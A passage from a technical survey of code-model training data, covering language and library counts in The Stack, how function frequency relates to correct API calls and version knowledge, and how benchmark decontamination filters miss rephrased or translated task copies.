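Even counts of repositories differ widely. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, find only 684,596 Python repositories because they count only those whose owners tagged them with the language's name. They argue that tags undercount every language equally, so the ratios between languages still hold. That seems doubtful for the deliberately strange languages they study, such as Brainfuck. A repository tagged with Brainfuck may contain a Brainfuck interpreter written in C, and one tagged "shakespeare" may be about the plays instead of the programming language.

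### Haskell and the StarCoder2 models

Of the three StarCoder2 models, only the largest trained on the 4.17 GB of Haskell. The 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models trained on `train-smol`, which has 17 programming languages, including less common ones such as Lua and R, but not Haskell. BigCode reasoned that small models have limited capacity and would do better with less variety. So a language can be in The Stack v2 but not in the source code a given model trained on.

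The two smaller models could still have been trained on some Haskell from other sources. Their training data includes crawled documentation, in which Haskell is among the 20 most common languages, and the pairs of source code and compiler output, some of which BigCode made with the Haskell compiler GHC. Rosetta Code, Stack Overflow answers, issues and pull requests can also contain Haskell. Even `train-smol` includes Markdown files, so it could contain a Haskell project's introductory page, with its code examples, without the project's source files.

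The paper gives no total for this scattered Haskell. It is probably far less than StarCoder2-15B received, since the documentation and compiler pairs total only 7.6 billion tokens across all languages. But StarCoder2-3B has still seen some Haskell, so a test of whether it can learn the language from a few examples wouldn't show how it handles an unfamiliar one.

### Proof languages

Coverage of languages for machine-checked proofs is much thinner. Azerbayev and colleagues published token counts for AlgebraicStack, a collection of 11 billion tokens of mathematical code that they used to train Llemma:

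| Language | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|
| Python | 6,098.8 |
| Isabelle | 1,089.7 |
| Lean | 285.6 |
| Coq | 281.9 |
| Agda | 35.2 |
| Idris | 10.9 |
| Haskell | 9.1 |

Isabelle, Lean, Coq and Agda are mainly for proofs, while Idris is a programming language that can also express them. The collection includes proof steps that the team extracted from Lean and Isabelle, so the counts for these two languages probably include more than the code people wrote. Nearly all the data dates from April 2023 or earlier.

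The Haskell count is a poor measure of how much Haskell there is, because the team kept only files that import certain libraries for numerical work, statistics or complex numbers. The 9.1 million tokens that passed this filter are under 1% of the rough estimate for Haskell in BigCode's training set.

To show how scarce proof code is, Azerbayev and colleagues compare 322 MB of Lean in The Stack with over 700 GB of Python, a ratio of more than 2,000 to 1. But the Python figure seems to predate license filtering. Kocetkov and colleagues list 738 GB of Python before filtering and 191 GB after, and BigCode released only the permissively licensed code. If the Lean figure describes the released data, the ratio is closer to 600 to 1.

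### How licenses and hosting skew the counts

Permissive licenses are more common in some languages than in others. Kocetkov and colleagues report that about 10% of the code they collected was permissively licensed, but less than 4% of the SQL, Batchfile and TypeScript. They warn that this may bias how the dataset represents those languages. Their own file counts give a different picture:

| Language | Permissive share of bytes | Permissive share of files |
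|---|---|---|
| Rust | 51% | 49% |
| Haskell | 44% | 45% |
| Python | 26% | 22% |
| TypeScript | 3% | 26% |
| SQL | 1% | 12% |
| All 30 languages | 11% | 19% |

TypeScript files are permissively licensed more often than average. The low permissively licensed share of TypeScript bytes must therefore come from very large files without a permissive license, which may be generated code or data. For SQL, the bias appears whether we count files or bytes, though it is much smaller by files.

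License filtering raises Haskell's share of the bytes in the 30 languages from about one in 1,900 to one in 450, because Haskell programmers choose permissive licenses more often. A filtered corpus can therefore make a language look more popular than it is on GitHub.

The Stack v2 reduced this bias by also keeping files without a license, but it still excludes copyleft code and so underrepresents languages whose users favor copyleft licenses. Between the deduplicated releases of versions 1 and 2, R grew from 0.30 GB to 22.39 GB, while Haskell only about doubled, from 2.36 GB to 5.11 GB. People use R mostly for statistics, and much of its growth may be unlicensed coursework and data analysis. The switch to go-enry happened at the same time, so the license change may not explain all of the growth.

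The source code in versions 2 and 3 comes only from GitHub, so if a language's community works elsewhere, its code is included only if someone has copied it there. Azerbayev and colleagues, for example, took their Isabelle files from a GitHub mirror of the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of Isabelle proofs. Without that mirror, a crawl of GitHub could have missed most of these proofs. Companies also have in-house languages with no public code, which is why Giagnorio and colleagues study what they call no-resource languages.

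### How well a language's share predicts scores

A language's share of a corpus matters most when it is close to zero. Giagnorio and colleagues translated 227 hard programming tasks into nine languages and tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The models solved about 59–89% of the tasks in Python and Java and 27–84% in five less common languages, including Haskell. They solved 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages. Before March 2024, GitHub had only 560 repositories for Gleam and 7 for MoonBit.

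The team then collected code from only 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories and trained open models on it, which raised the models' scores to around 15%. Restoring the models' ability to follow instructions raised the scores above 25%.

Sharma and Chopra find an even larger gap with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but none solved more than 11.2% in any of five esoteric languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. Scarcity can't be the only reason, because the inventors of these languages deliberately made them hard to use. The best score was in Befunge-98, which has 86 tagged repositories, while the best score in Brainfuck, which has 2,028, was 6.2%.

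Among languages with at least a gigabyte or so of code, the amount of training code is only weakly related to a model's benchmark score. Lozhkov and colleagues give both figures for 16 languages, using the 15-billion-parameter model's scores on translated HumanEval tasks. The rank correlation is only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that more code always went with a higher score. The model solved 33.9% of the tasks in Java, with 200 GB of code, and 33.2% in Julia, with 1.83 GB. The 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 17 languages, scored only 14.2% in R, which is one of them, but 19.9% in Julia and 18.9% in Scala, which are not.

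One reason is that some languages are easier to learn than others. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 small models, each on one of seven languages, and fitted a formula of this form separately for each language:

$$L=L_\infty+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other values are constants fitted to the results, including *L*∞, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. *L*∞ was lowest for C# and highest for Python, but Python also gained the most from extra data, so equal amounts of code in different languages don't produce equal losses. Loss isn't a benchmark score, though, and the team tested no rare languages.

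Models also carry over what they learn from one language to another, which a language's share of the corpus doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues found that training on Java data once, plus an equal amount of C#, gave about 20% lower loss on Java than training on the same Java data twice. Python results got slightly worse with most of the languages they added. In *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025), further training of an earlier StarCoder model on Python improved its results in less common languages by 7–16% at describing code and 5–18% at finding it.

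Translated code weakens the link further. Yang and colleagues also trained models on programs in several languages, either in random order or with each program next to its translation. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the pairing more than doubled the Java score, from 14.56% to 32.28%, but lowered the Python score from 34.15% to 26.22%. The average over five languages barely changed, from 32.46% to 33.79%.

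StarCoder2's training data included Python functions translated into Lua, Racket and OCaml. The 15-billion-parameter model scored 43.8% in Lua, higher than in C++, even though the data had 14 times as much C++ code as Lua code. Its Lua score was 17 points above that of the previous StarCoder model of the same size. But the Perl score rose by 21 points without any of these translations, so Lua's gain may have other causes.

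Racket is a better test because BigCode's list of excluded file types includes `.rkt`, its usual extension. If the list is accurate, very little ordinary Racket code reached the training set, yet the score nearly doubled from 11.8% to 22.4%. The translated functions are probably the main reason, though related languages such as Scheme may have helped. These functions are in the extras, so the per-language figures for source code don't include them.

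## Measuring how much of a library a corpus holds

A model can learn a library from the library's source files, copies vendored into other projects, programs that call the library, and documentation or questions about it. A corpus can contain much more of one of these than another. For example, nearly every Java program calls Java's standard library, but the library's main implementation, OpenJDK, has a copyleft license, and The Stack v2 excludes copyleft code. The Stack v2 should therefore contain an enormous number of calls to the library and very little of its source.

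### Own files and vendored copies

The simplest check is to look up the library's repository with "Am I in The Stack", an online tool that shows which of a developer's GitHub repositories are in the dataset. BigCode built it for developers who might want to opt out, but it also shows whether a library's repository, such as NumPy's, is there. It doesn't show how many of the repository's files remained after filtering.

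A lookup can also miss text that the corpus lists under another repository's name. When several repositories contain an identical file, version 1 lists only the first repository in alphabetical order, according to BigCode's *The Stack dedup*. Near-duplicate removal has a similar effect because it favors repositories with more stars. If a famous project has vendored a small library, the library's files may appear only under that project's name. A library could also be in one release and missing from the next because the license rules changed. Release 1.0 of The Stack accepted three weak copyleft licenses (MPL, EPL and LGPL), and release 1.1 dropped them.

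Version 3 includes a flag, set by go-enry, that marks vendored files. go-enry uses the file's path, so it recognizes folders such as `node_modules` and `third_party` but misses a library file pasted into `src`. The flag also doesn't identify the library, so it is better to count copies of a particular library by computing the identifiers of the files in an official release and looking them up in Hugging Face's full corpus. This finds identical copies and their near-duplicates, even if the corpus excludes the library's own repository.

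This still misses older versions that differ too much from the release, as well as minified JavaScript, in which a tool has shortened the names and squeezed the code onto a few long lines.

### Standard libraries

The gap between how much of a library's source a corpus holds and how often the corpus's code uses that library is often widest for standard libraries. The GNU C Library, which most Linux systems use, has a copyleft license, and its developers work outside GitHub. Either fact could keep its source out of The Stack, yet calls to its `printf` function are common throughout the C code there. The Haskell compiler GHC is also developed outside GitHub, on its own server.

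Counting imports also works badly for features that need no import statement. Python programs can use `len` without importing anything, and Haskell loads its basic module, Prelude, automatically. Their import counts would be close to zero, although almost every program uses them.

Models probably know standard libraries better than most other libraries. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) notes that Python's standard library changes much less than separately installed ones, and cites a 2024 benchmark on which models did better when a task needed only the standard library. The library's stability and heavy use could each explain that result, but those tasks may have been easier.

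### Counting calls: the example of Data.Map

Counting imports is the easiest way to measure how much other people's code uses a library. But an import count doesn't show how often each file calls the library, which may be never or a thousand times. Counting calls is harder because programmers rarely write a function's full name.

Haskell's `Data.Map` is a module for tables that store a value under each key. A typical program uses it like this:

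```haskell
import qualified Data.Map as M

price :: String -> M.Map String Int -> Maybe Int
price item table = M.lookup item table
```

The first line shortens the module's name to `M`, so a text search for `Data.Map.lookup` finds nothing in this file. A search for `M.lookup` finds the call, but also matches programs where `M` stands for a different module, such as `Data.IntMap`. A search for `import qualified Data.Map` finds the file, but also every file that imports `Data.Map.Strict` the same way.

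Whether to include `Data.Map.Strict` depends on which function is being counted. It shares `lookup` with `Data.Map`, so a count of lookups should include both modules. Uses of `insertWith` should be counted separately for each module, because the strict version computes each new value right away.

Version 3 makes this kind of count practical because it stores the text of distinct files in a separate folder for each language. With the Haskell folder downloaded, a query in the database program DuckDB could look like this:

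```sql
WITH files AS (
    SELECT content, dedup_cluster, repo_ids,
           regexp_extract(content,
               '(?m)^import\s+qualified\s+(Data\.Map(?:\.Strict)?)\s+as\s+(\w+)',
               ['module', 'prefix']) AS m
    FROM 'contents/language=Haskell/*.parquet'
)
SELECT m.module AS module,
       count(*) AS distinct_files,
       count(DISTINCT dedup_cluster) AS duplicate_groups,
       sum(len(repo_ids)) AS repository_copies,
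       sum(len(regexp_extract_all(content,
           '\b' || m.prefix || '\.lookup\b'))) AS lookups
FROM files
WHERE m.module <> ''
GROUP BY m.module;
```

The upper part finds the import line in each file and extracts the module and its short name. The lower part counts how often that short name comes before `.lookup`. The final `\b` stops the pattern from matching longer names such as `M.lookupMin`.

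The result would have one row for `Data.Map` and one for `Data.Map.Strict`, each with four counts. The counts within each row can differ a lot. If 500 repositories had exact copies of a tutorial file with three lookups, that file would add 1 to the distinct files, at most 1 to the duplicate groups, 500 to the repository copies and 3 to the lookups.

The query is still an approximation. It misses the newer spelling `import Data.Map qualified as M` and imports that bring in `lookup` without a prefix. If a file imports both modules, the query uses only the first import. It also counts lookups in comments and skips literate Haskell, a format for mixing code with prose, because go-enry classifies it as a separate language. A parser, which analyzes the structure of the code instead of matching text, would solve most of these problems but take longer to set up and run.

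Python adds another difficulty, because many calls go through a variable. The call `dt.loc()` doesn't show that `dt` is a Pandas table. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) handled this by looking for an earlier line such as `dt = pandas.DataFrame(...)`, which doesn't work if the table comes from another file. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) used a more thorough method, taking projects that name an exact library version and matching each call against the functions in that version.

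### Documentation and questions

To collect documentation for BigCode, Lozhkov and colleagues started with the most popular libraries on 13 package managers, the services programmers use to install libraries. These include PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript but not Hackage, the main one for Haskell. They also crawled 23 documentation websites, including DevDocs, which carries Haskell's standard documentation. The manual for `Data.Map` therefore had a good chance of being included, but a small Haskell library's manual probably did not.

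The Stack Overflow data has a similar bias. BigCode dropped questions with fewer than three answers, and a question about an obscure library may well get only one.

Searching these texts for a library's name gives only a rough count, because it misses questions that never mention the library, such as one about grouping rows that shows only a variable named `df`. Documentation can also lag behind the code. Cipollone and colleagues found that `torch.Size`, part of the machine-learning library PyTorch since its earliest releases, was missing from the official documentation until July 2024. Before then, a model could have learned about it only from code and discussions.

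Version 3 leaves out these extra sources, so what remains is mostly code comments and text files from project repositories.

### From a count to what the model reads

The number of times a function appears in a corpus differs from the number of times a model is trained on it. If the count covers the raw data, removing near-duplicates reduces the number of times the model is trained on the function. Repeated epochs increase it. StarCoder2-15B, for example, was trained about 45 times on a function that occurs ten times in its training set.

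The model also doesn't always receive a call together with the import that identifies its module. BigCode did most of the training on stretches of 4,096 tokens. In a long file, `M.lookup` could be in a different stretch from the line that defines `M`, and the model would have to guess the module from the surrounding code. The final stage used stretches of 16,384 tokens, which made this less common.

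A corpus that takes only the latest commit of each repository contains one version of a library's source, but calls written for many versions. For example, PyTorch replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, and then replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. A snapshot from 2023 contains PyTorch's source as it was in 2023, but it also contains projects that haven't been updated since 2018 and still call `torch.gels`.

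Old library versions stay in use for a long time. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files that list the libraries a project needs. For PyTorch, NumPy and the scientific library SciPy, the listed versions covered nearly the whole release history, and many were several years old. Vendored copies could also preserve old source code, but near-duplicate removal usually drops copies close to the current version.

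### How frequency relates to correct calls

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that these counts matter. To avoid leakage, the team wrote 622 short Python tasks from scratch. Each task requires one particular function for controlling Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. It gives the imports and a comment describing what to do, and stops just before the function call.

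To measure frequency, the team selected files in The Stack v2 that import the relevant library or have a word like "aws" or "azure" in their path. They then counted how often each function's name appeared in a call or a definition. An answer was valid if it named the right function and its arguments fit that function, whatever their values. These are the shares of valid calls:

| Model | Over 100 occurrences | 11–100 | 0–10 |
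|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |

The models are now old, but the pattern is informative. StarCoder2-3B nearly matched GPT-4o on common functions but did far worse on rare ones. In more than half of their failures on rare functions, the largest models called a function that doesn't exist.

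The counts are rough, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Many of Amazon's services have a function named `list_tags_for_resource`, for example, and counting by name adds them together, so a function from a little-used service could look common. Such mistakes would normally weaken the relationship between frequency and correct use, so they are unlikely to have created it. The counts also include definitions, which mixes a library's own source with its use by others, so we can't tell from the study which of the two helps a model more.

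Rare functions might also be harder to call for other reasons. The team tried to limit this by choosing functions with a similar spread of required arguments in each group. A second experiment suggests that the models mainly lacked information. When the prompt included the right function's name and arguments, StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls over all tasks rose from 41.8% to 86.8%.

However, wrong documentation lowered GPT-4o's result on common functions from 93.7% to 54.6% when the search found the right entry only half the time.

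### Which version a model knows

Frequency counts usually combine all versions of a library, so they don't show whether a model knows the current one. Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of outdated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. In public code, they found 9,022 functions that called an outdated library function and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut off each one just before that call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5 and StarCoder2-3B, write the next line.

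The models used either the outdated function or its replacement only 9–23% of the time. In those cases, they used the outdated one 25–38% of the time. This figure depends heavily on the mix of test cases. Outdated code supplied 32% of them, so a model that always continued in the style of the original would have used the outdated function 32% of the time. The models came close to doing that, using the outdated function 70–90% of the time in outdated code but only 9–18% of the time in current code.

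The share of outdated calls in public code doesn't fully predict how often models use them. For SciPy, outdated functions made up 14% of the examples, but most models chose them in roughly 30–50% of the cases that counted, though there were few such cases, so this estimate is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that models had more trouble when a function had only moved, as when `torch.lstsq` became `torch.linalg.lstsq`, because the code around the old and new calls looks much the same.

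Other early benchmarks specify a library version and test whether a model can write code that works with it. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of the 116 problems in the first GitChameleon benchmark, even with ten attempts at each. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that the best models succeeded 48–51% of the time on a later version, *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025).

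*LibEvoBench* covers newer models, up to GPT-5.5, and is much larger, with over 124,000 test cases from 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Cipollone and colleagues divided the functions into stable ones, which stayed the same in all the versions, and evolving ones, which appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones. The largest gap was in listing the parameters of SciPy functions from memory, where GPT-5.5 scored 99.0 on stable functions and 80.1 on evolving ones.

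Newer models have closed much of the gap. Given a description of an evolving PyTorch function, GPT-4.1 named it 60.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.3%. Contrary to the general pattern, GPT-4.1 and several other models did slightly better on evolving NumPy functions than on stable ones when filling in calls in real code.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are largely "version-oblivious", partly because stating the version in the prompt barely helped. On evolving PyTorch functions, GPT-5.5 went from 89.0% to 90.4%, a gain within the margin of error. But the test used real code written for the stated version, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such code already gives models strong hints about which version to use. Stating the version may therefore have added little information.

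The models had no tools and answered without reasoning first, whereas a programming agent can check which version is installed. Letting three of them reason first raised their PyTorch scores, but the gap still widened at the same rate toward recent releases.

How often a function appears in public code may explain part of the gap. A function that has stayed the same for years has had more time to accumulate calls than one that appeared last year. When models named the wrong function, they almost never chose one from a different version, which fits this explanation better than confusion between versions. But when GPT-5.5 listed the parameters of functions whose signatures had changed, 4–6% of its answers were parameters from another version. Counting how often each version of a function appears in a corpus would help separate the two causes. Cipollone and colleagues didn't do this, and Jain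 and colleagues counted all versions together.

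## Removing benchmark items from a corpus, and what the filters miss

Developers who publish benchmark scores usually try to delete the benchmark's tasks from their training data first. This step, called decontamination, can only remove text that the developer thought to look for, and only from the places they thought to check.

### How benchmark items reach the training data

Matton and colleagues describe three sources of contamination. The first is benchmark text in the training data. Makers of coding benchmarks usually publish them on GitHub, and others copy the files into their own projects. The team searched GitHub for each HumanEval task and got a median of 99 hits per task, many of them exact duplicates from copies of the whole dataset.

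Users also post their own solutions. *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (2024) says that code datasets need decontamination because contest solutions are frequently posted. This affects APPS most, since its problems come from contest and practice sites. Posted solutions often contain only code, so a search for the problem's description would miss them.

Some benchmarks use tasks that were already public. Most of the bug fixes in SWE-bench had been on GitHub for years before the benchmark existed, so a corpus could contain them even if nobody had copied the benchmark.

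The second source is synthetic data. Many developers have a language model write programming exercises with solutions, then train another model on them. If the first model was trained on HumanEval, it may write HumanEval tasks in new words. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports reworded versions of 21 HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

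Matton and colleagues found many such matches in evol-instruct, a synthetic set of 110,000 examples. Adding this set to the training data of Command R, a model from their company, Cohere, raised its HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score on their own new, harder benchmark didn't change. They point out that the number of short, self-contained exercises is limited, so a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them without copying any.

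The third source is the choice of which version of a model to release. Developers save many versions during training and may release the one with the best HumanEval score. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so the score of a model that passes half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If ten equally good versions had independent results, the best would score about 6 points above their average. The real gain is probably smaller, because versions of one model mostly pass the same tasks. No filter can prevent this, because it doesn't depend on benchmark text in the training data.

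### StarCoder2's filter, step by step

BigCode first found benchmark tasks in its data after it had trained on them. Kocetkov and colleagues searched their Python files for the exact descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP, and found HumanEval descriptions in 338 files and an MBPP description in one. They then removed the contaminated files from two of their datasets and repeated the training.

BigCode filtered the training data for the first StarCoder model to remove benchmark items. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that this removed 558 Python files, more than in any other language. That is about one in 20,000 of the model's 12 million Python files.

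Lozhkov and colleagues used the same list of benchmark texts for StarCoder2:

| Benchmark | Text that the filter looked for |
|---|---|
| HumanEval and MBPP | Descriptions (docstrings) and solutions |
| APPS | Descriptions |
| DS-1000 | Prompts |
| GSM8K | Questions |

The new filter ignored whitespace. For example, `return [i + 1 for i in l]` and `return [i+1 for i in l]` both become `return[i+1foriinl]`, so they match. Solutions that differ only in indentation or line breaks also match. If a file contained any of the listed texts, BigCode removed the whole file.

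The choice of texts leaves some gaps. The filter didn't look for APPS solutions, so a file containing only the code for an APPS problem could stay in the corpus. It did look for DS-1000's prompts, but DS-1000 altered more than half of the Stack Overflow problems it started from, so an original question and its answers could stay even when the filter looked for the altered version.

BigCode applied the filter to source code, pull requests, issues, notebooks, Stack Overflow and OpenWebMath. It exempted documentation, research preprints, Wikipedia and LHQ, the group of small math and coding datasets. Benchmark items could remain in the exempted sources, because papers about code models often print a HumanEval task as an example and a programming tutorial might walk through one. The paper's table of processing steps omits the intermediate representations, so it is unclear whether BigCode checked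 the approximately 4 million contest solutions in that part of the data.

BigCode filtered the pull requests only for text from the five benchmarks in the table. SWE-bench was not one of them, so a SWE-bench bug report followed by its fix would have passed the filter. The limit on pull requests from large projects probably kept most such pairs out, though not by design. The filter's stated purpose was to keep StarCoder2's scores on BigCode's own test benchmarks from being inflated, and it offers no protection to someone who later tests the model on a different benchmark.

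A developer also can't filter for a benchmark that doesn't exist yet. If a team builds a benchmark next year from bug fixes that are on GitHub today, this year's models may have been trained on those fixes. The developer can search the old corpus for the new tasks, but would have to retrain the model to remove their effect.

Even for a benchmark on the list, the choice of release matters. In the forum thread *Which Dataset(s) correspond to exact training filtered data for StarCoder models?*, a user checking for contamination had found two datasets that might be the training data. A BigCode member replied that the models had trained on a filtered version of the deduplicated Stack. A developer who trains on the larger release therefore can't assume that BigCode has removed HumanEval from it.

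The Stack v3 appears not to have been decontaminated, since Hugging Face lists no such step in its pipeline. Leaving benchmark tasks in lets researchers search the released corpus for them, but a developer who assumes that version 3 inherited StarCoder2's filter will train on any copies it contains.

### Small changes that defeat a text match

HumanEval's `sum_to_n` task, which asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*, shows how little has to change. Here is the reference solution, followed by three rewritten versions:

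```python
# Reference solution
def sum_to_n(n: int):
    return sum(range(n + 1))

# Renamed
def total(limit):
    return sum(range(limit + 1))

# Equivalent algorithm
def sum_to_n(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

```javascript
// Translation into JavaScript
function sumToN(n) {
  let total = 0;
  for (let i = 1; i <= n; i++) total += i;
  return total;
}
```

None of the three rewritten versions contains the text of the reference solution. StarCoder2's filter would still remove them if they kept the original description word for word, but rewording it to "add up the integers from 1 to n" eliminates that match too. The version in CodeAlpaca combines most of these changes, with a reworded request, a new function name and a loop in place of `sum`.

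Many developers instead look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3. This method catches partial copies but can miss very short solutions. For example, `return sum(range(n + 1))` has only ten tokens, even counting each bracket as one, so it can't produce a 13-token match on its own.

Comparing syntax trees solves the renaming problem, because a syntax tree represents a program's structure, which is the same in the renamed function as in the original. *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* describes a team that used a plagiarism detection tool to compare trees this way. However, the version that multiplies instead of summing has a different tree, and so does the JavaScript loop.

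Another method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings can match a reworded description, but someone has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match.

### Training on rephrased tasks

Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed in 2023 how much a model can gain from copies that a text match misses. They had a strong language model rewrite the HumanEval tasks with different names, coding style and implementation, and also translate them into five other programming languages. They then trained two CodeLlama models on the results and tested them on the original tasks. These are the pass@1 scores:

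| Training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Tasks rewritten in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Tasks translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Tasks translated into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Original tasks | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4, then far more capable than either model, scored 67.0%. The models trained only on rewritten versions of the whole benchmark, which is much more concentrated than anything that happens by accident. A few reworded tasks scattered through hundreds of billions of tokens would have a smaller effect. But even the C versions, which share almost no text with the Python originals, raised the 13B model's score by 12 points.

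The team also tested how well four methods detect rewritten tasks. Each method classified 200 pairs of texts. Half of the pairs matched a task with its rewritten version, and the other half were random. The F1 score below combines the share of flagged pairs that match with the share of matching pairs that the method flags. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Exact copy | Rewritten in Python | In C | In JavaScript |
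|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Embeddings from a text search model | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embeddings, then a language model | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The zeros for shared runs are a little unfair, because the rewriting procedure checked each new version with a detection method such as n-gram overlap and tried again if the method flagged it. The zeros therefore show that a rewrite can escape detection, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase would.

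The team's own method, in the last row, uses embeddings to find the training examples closest to each task, then asks a model such as GPT-4 whether they match the task. It is much more accurate but harder to use on a whole corpus, because every file needs an embedding. The team searched samples of at most 16 gigabytes, and in at least some of these searches they checked only the closest example for each task. That is enough to show that a task leaked, but removing dozens of copies from a corpus would require checking dozens of examples per task.

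Spiesberger and colleagues reported in 2026 that reworded copies of benchmark items can raise scores about as much as exact ones. Yet many developers still rely on text matching. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) describes its decontamination as rigorous, but the check was a search for substrings of the benchmark's prompts and solutions.

Such a search can be falsely reassuring. *Magicoder* (2023) applied StarCoder's filter to about 75,000 exercises that a language model had written from snippets of GitHub code, and removed nine. It concludes that the exercises are unlikely to add leakage beyond what was in the snippets. But a model that writes new exercises rarely repeats a HumanEval description word for word, so the filter would have found very little even if many exercises paraphrased HumanEval problems.

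*AlchemistCoder* (2024) compared its training data with HumanEval and MBPP using n-grams, embeddings and syntax trees. Its filtering removed about 6% of the data, roughly 500 times the share removed by Magicoder's filtering. Part of that gap is unrelated to benchmarks, because the two datasets differ and the 6% includes some ordinary deduplication. But the number of matches a developer reports still depends heavily on the method used to find them.

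### Completing text after its removal

Even a filter that deletes every match may not stop a model from reproducing the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) by training models twice. The first time, they trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages.

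The team then deleted these 50-token passages from the data, trained new models from scratch and repeated the test. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. In the strictest version, they deleted every 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with any of the passages, and the new models still completed about 1%.

Many of the passages came from websites that use the same text on every page. One site has a page asking where the Irish McSweeney family comes from and what its coat of arms looks like, and another page asking the same about the English Ragsdale family. If the first page is removed, a model can still learn the text from the second and fill in the name. After the strictest filtering, the passages left were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case where a model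 had produced a passage without similar texts or a simple pattern to go on.

Code repositories contain a lot of text like this. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran the same experiment with OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the passages the model could complete were license notices and other boilerplate. Deleting a notice dated 2013 leaves the same notice dated 2014, and deleting the exact `sum_to_n` solution leaves every version with a different variable name.

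These results make it hard to define when a text is "in" a dataset. Liu and colleagues start from a common definition. If *G*ₙ(*x*) is the set of *n*-token runs in a text *x*, then *x* is a member of the dataset *D* when it shares at least one run with some document *d*:

$$\exists\, d\in D:\; G_n(x)\cap G_n(d)\neq\varnothing$$

No value of *n* works well. With *n* = 50, a text with one word changed in the middle may no longer count as a member, even though a model can learn the original from it. With *n* = 5, nearly every text is a member, because short phrases are common.

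The definition is also easy to evade. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, such as a news article, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, each token had a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one. After training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the original exactly, though the copies almost certainly contained no run of 50 tokens from it. A dishonest developer could do the same with a benchmark and truthfully report that the training data contained no long run of its text.

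Liu and colleagues argue that a better similarity measure wouldn't fully solve this, because the definition ignores other information that goes into training. Here, whoever made the damaged copies needed the original. They suggest, among other things, treating a group of similar texts as one unit of data. For benchmarks, this would mean checking whether the corpus contains any version of a task that could give away the answer, which is much harder than checking whether it contains a particular string.

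The experiment used English prose and small models, and it measured exact reproduction. On a coding benchmark, any program that passes the tests counts, so a model could benefit from a leaked solution even if it can't reproduce it exactly.

### The cost of stricter filters

A looser definition of a match catches more altered copies, but it also deletes code that has nothing to do with the benchmark. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) measured how often this happens with MinHash, the method BigCode uses to find near-duplicates. Its team compared 83 benchmarks with 46 million files from StarCoder's training data, and two people then checked each of the 6,691 pairs that MinHash flagged, with a third settling disagreements. They confirmed only 1,950. The results varied widely between benchmarks:

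| Benchmark | Pairs flagged | Real duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 84 | 84 |
| APPS | 240 | 193 |
| BugsInPy | 322 | 56 |
| SWE-bench | 2,175 | 221 |
| ConDefects | 205 | 8 |

Every match for QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with bugs, was real. For SWE-bench, nine out of ten matches were false. Even so, if BigCode had deleted every file in the 4,741 false pairs, it would have lost at most about 0.01% of the files.

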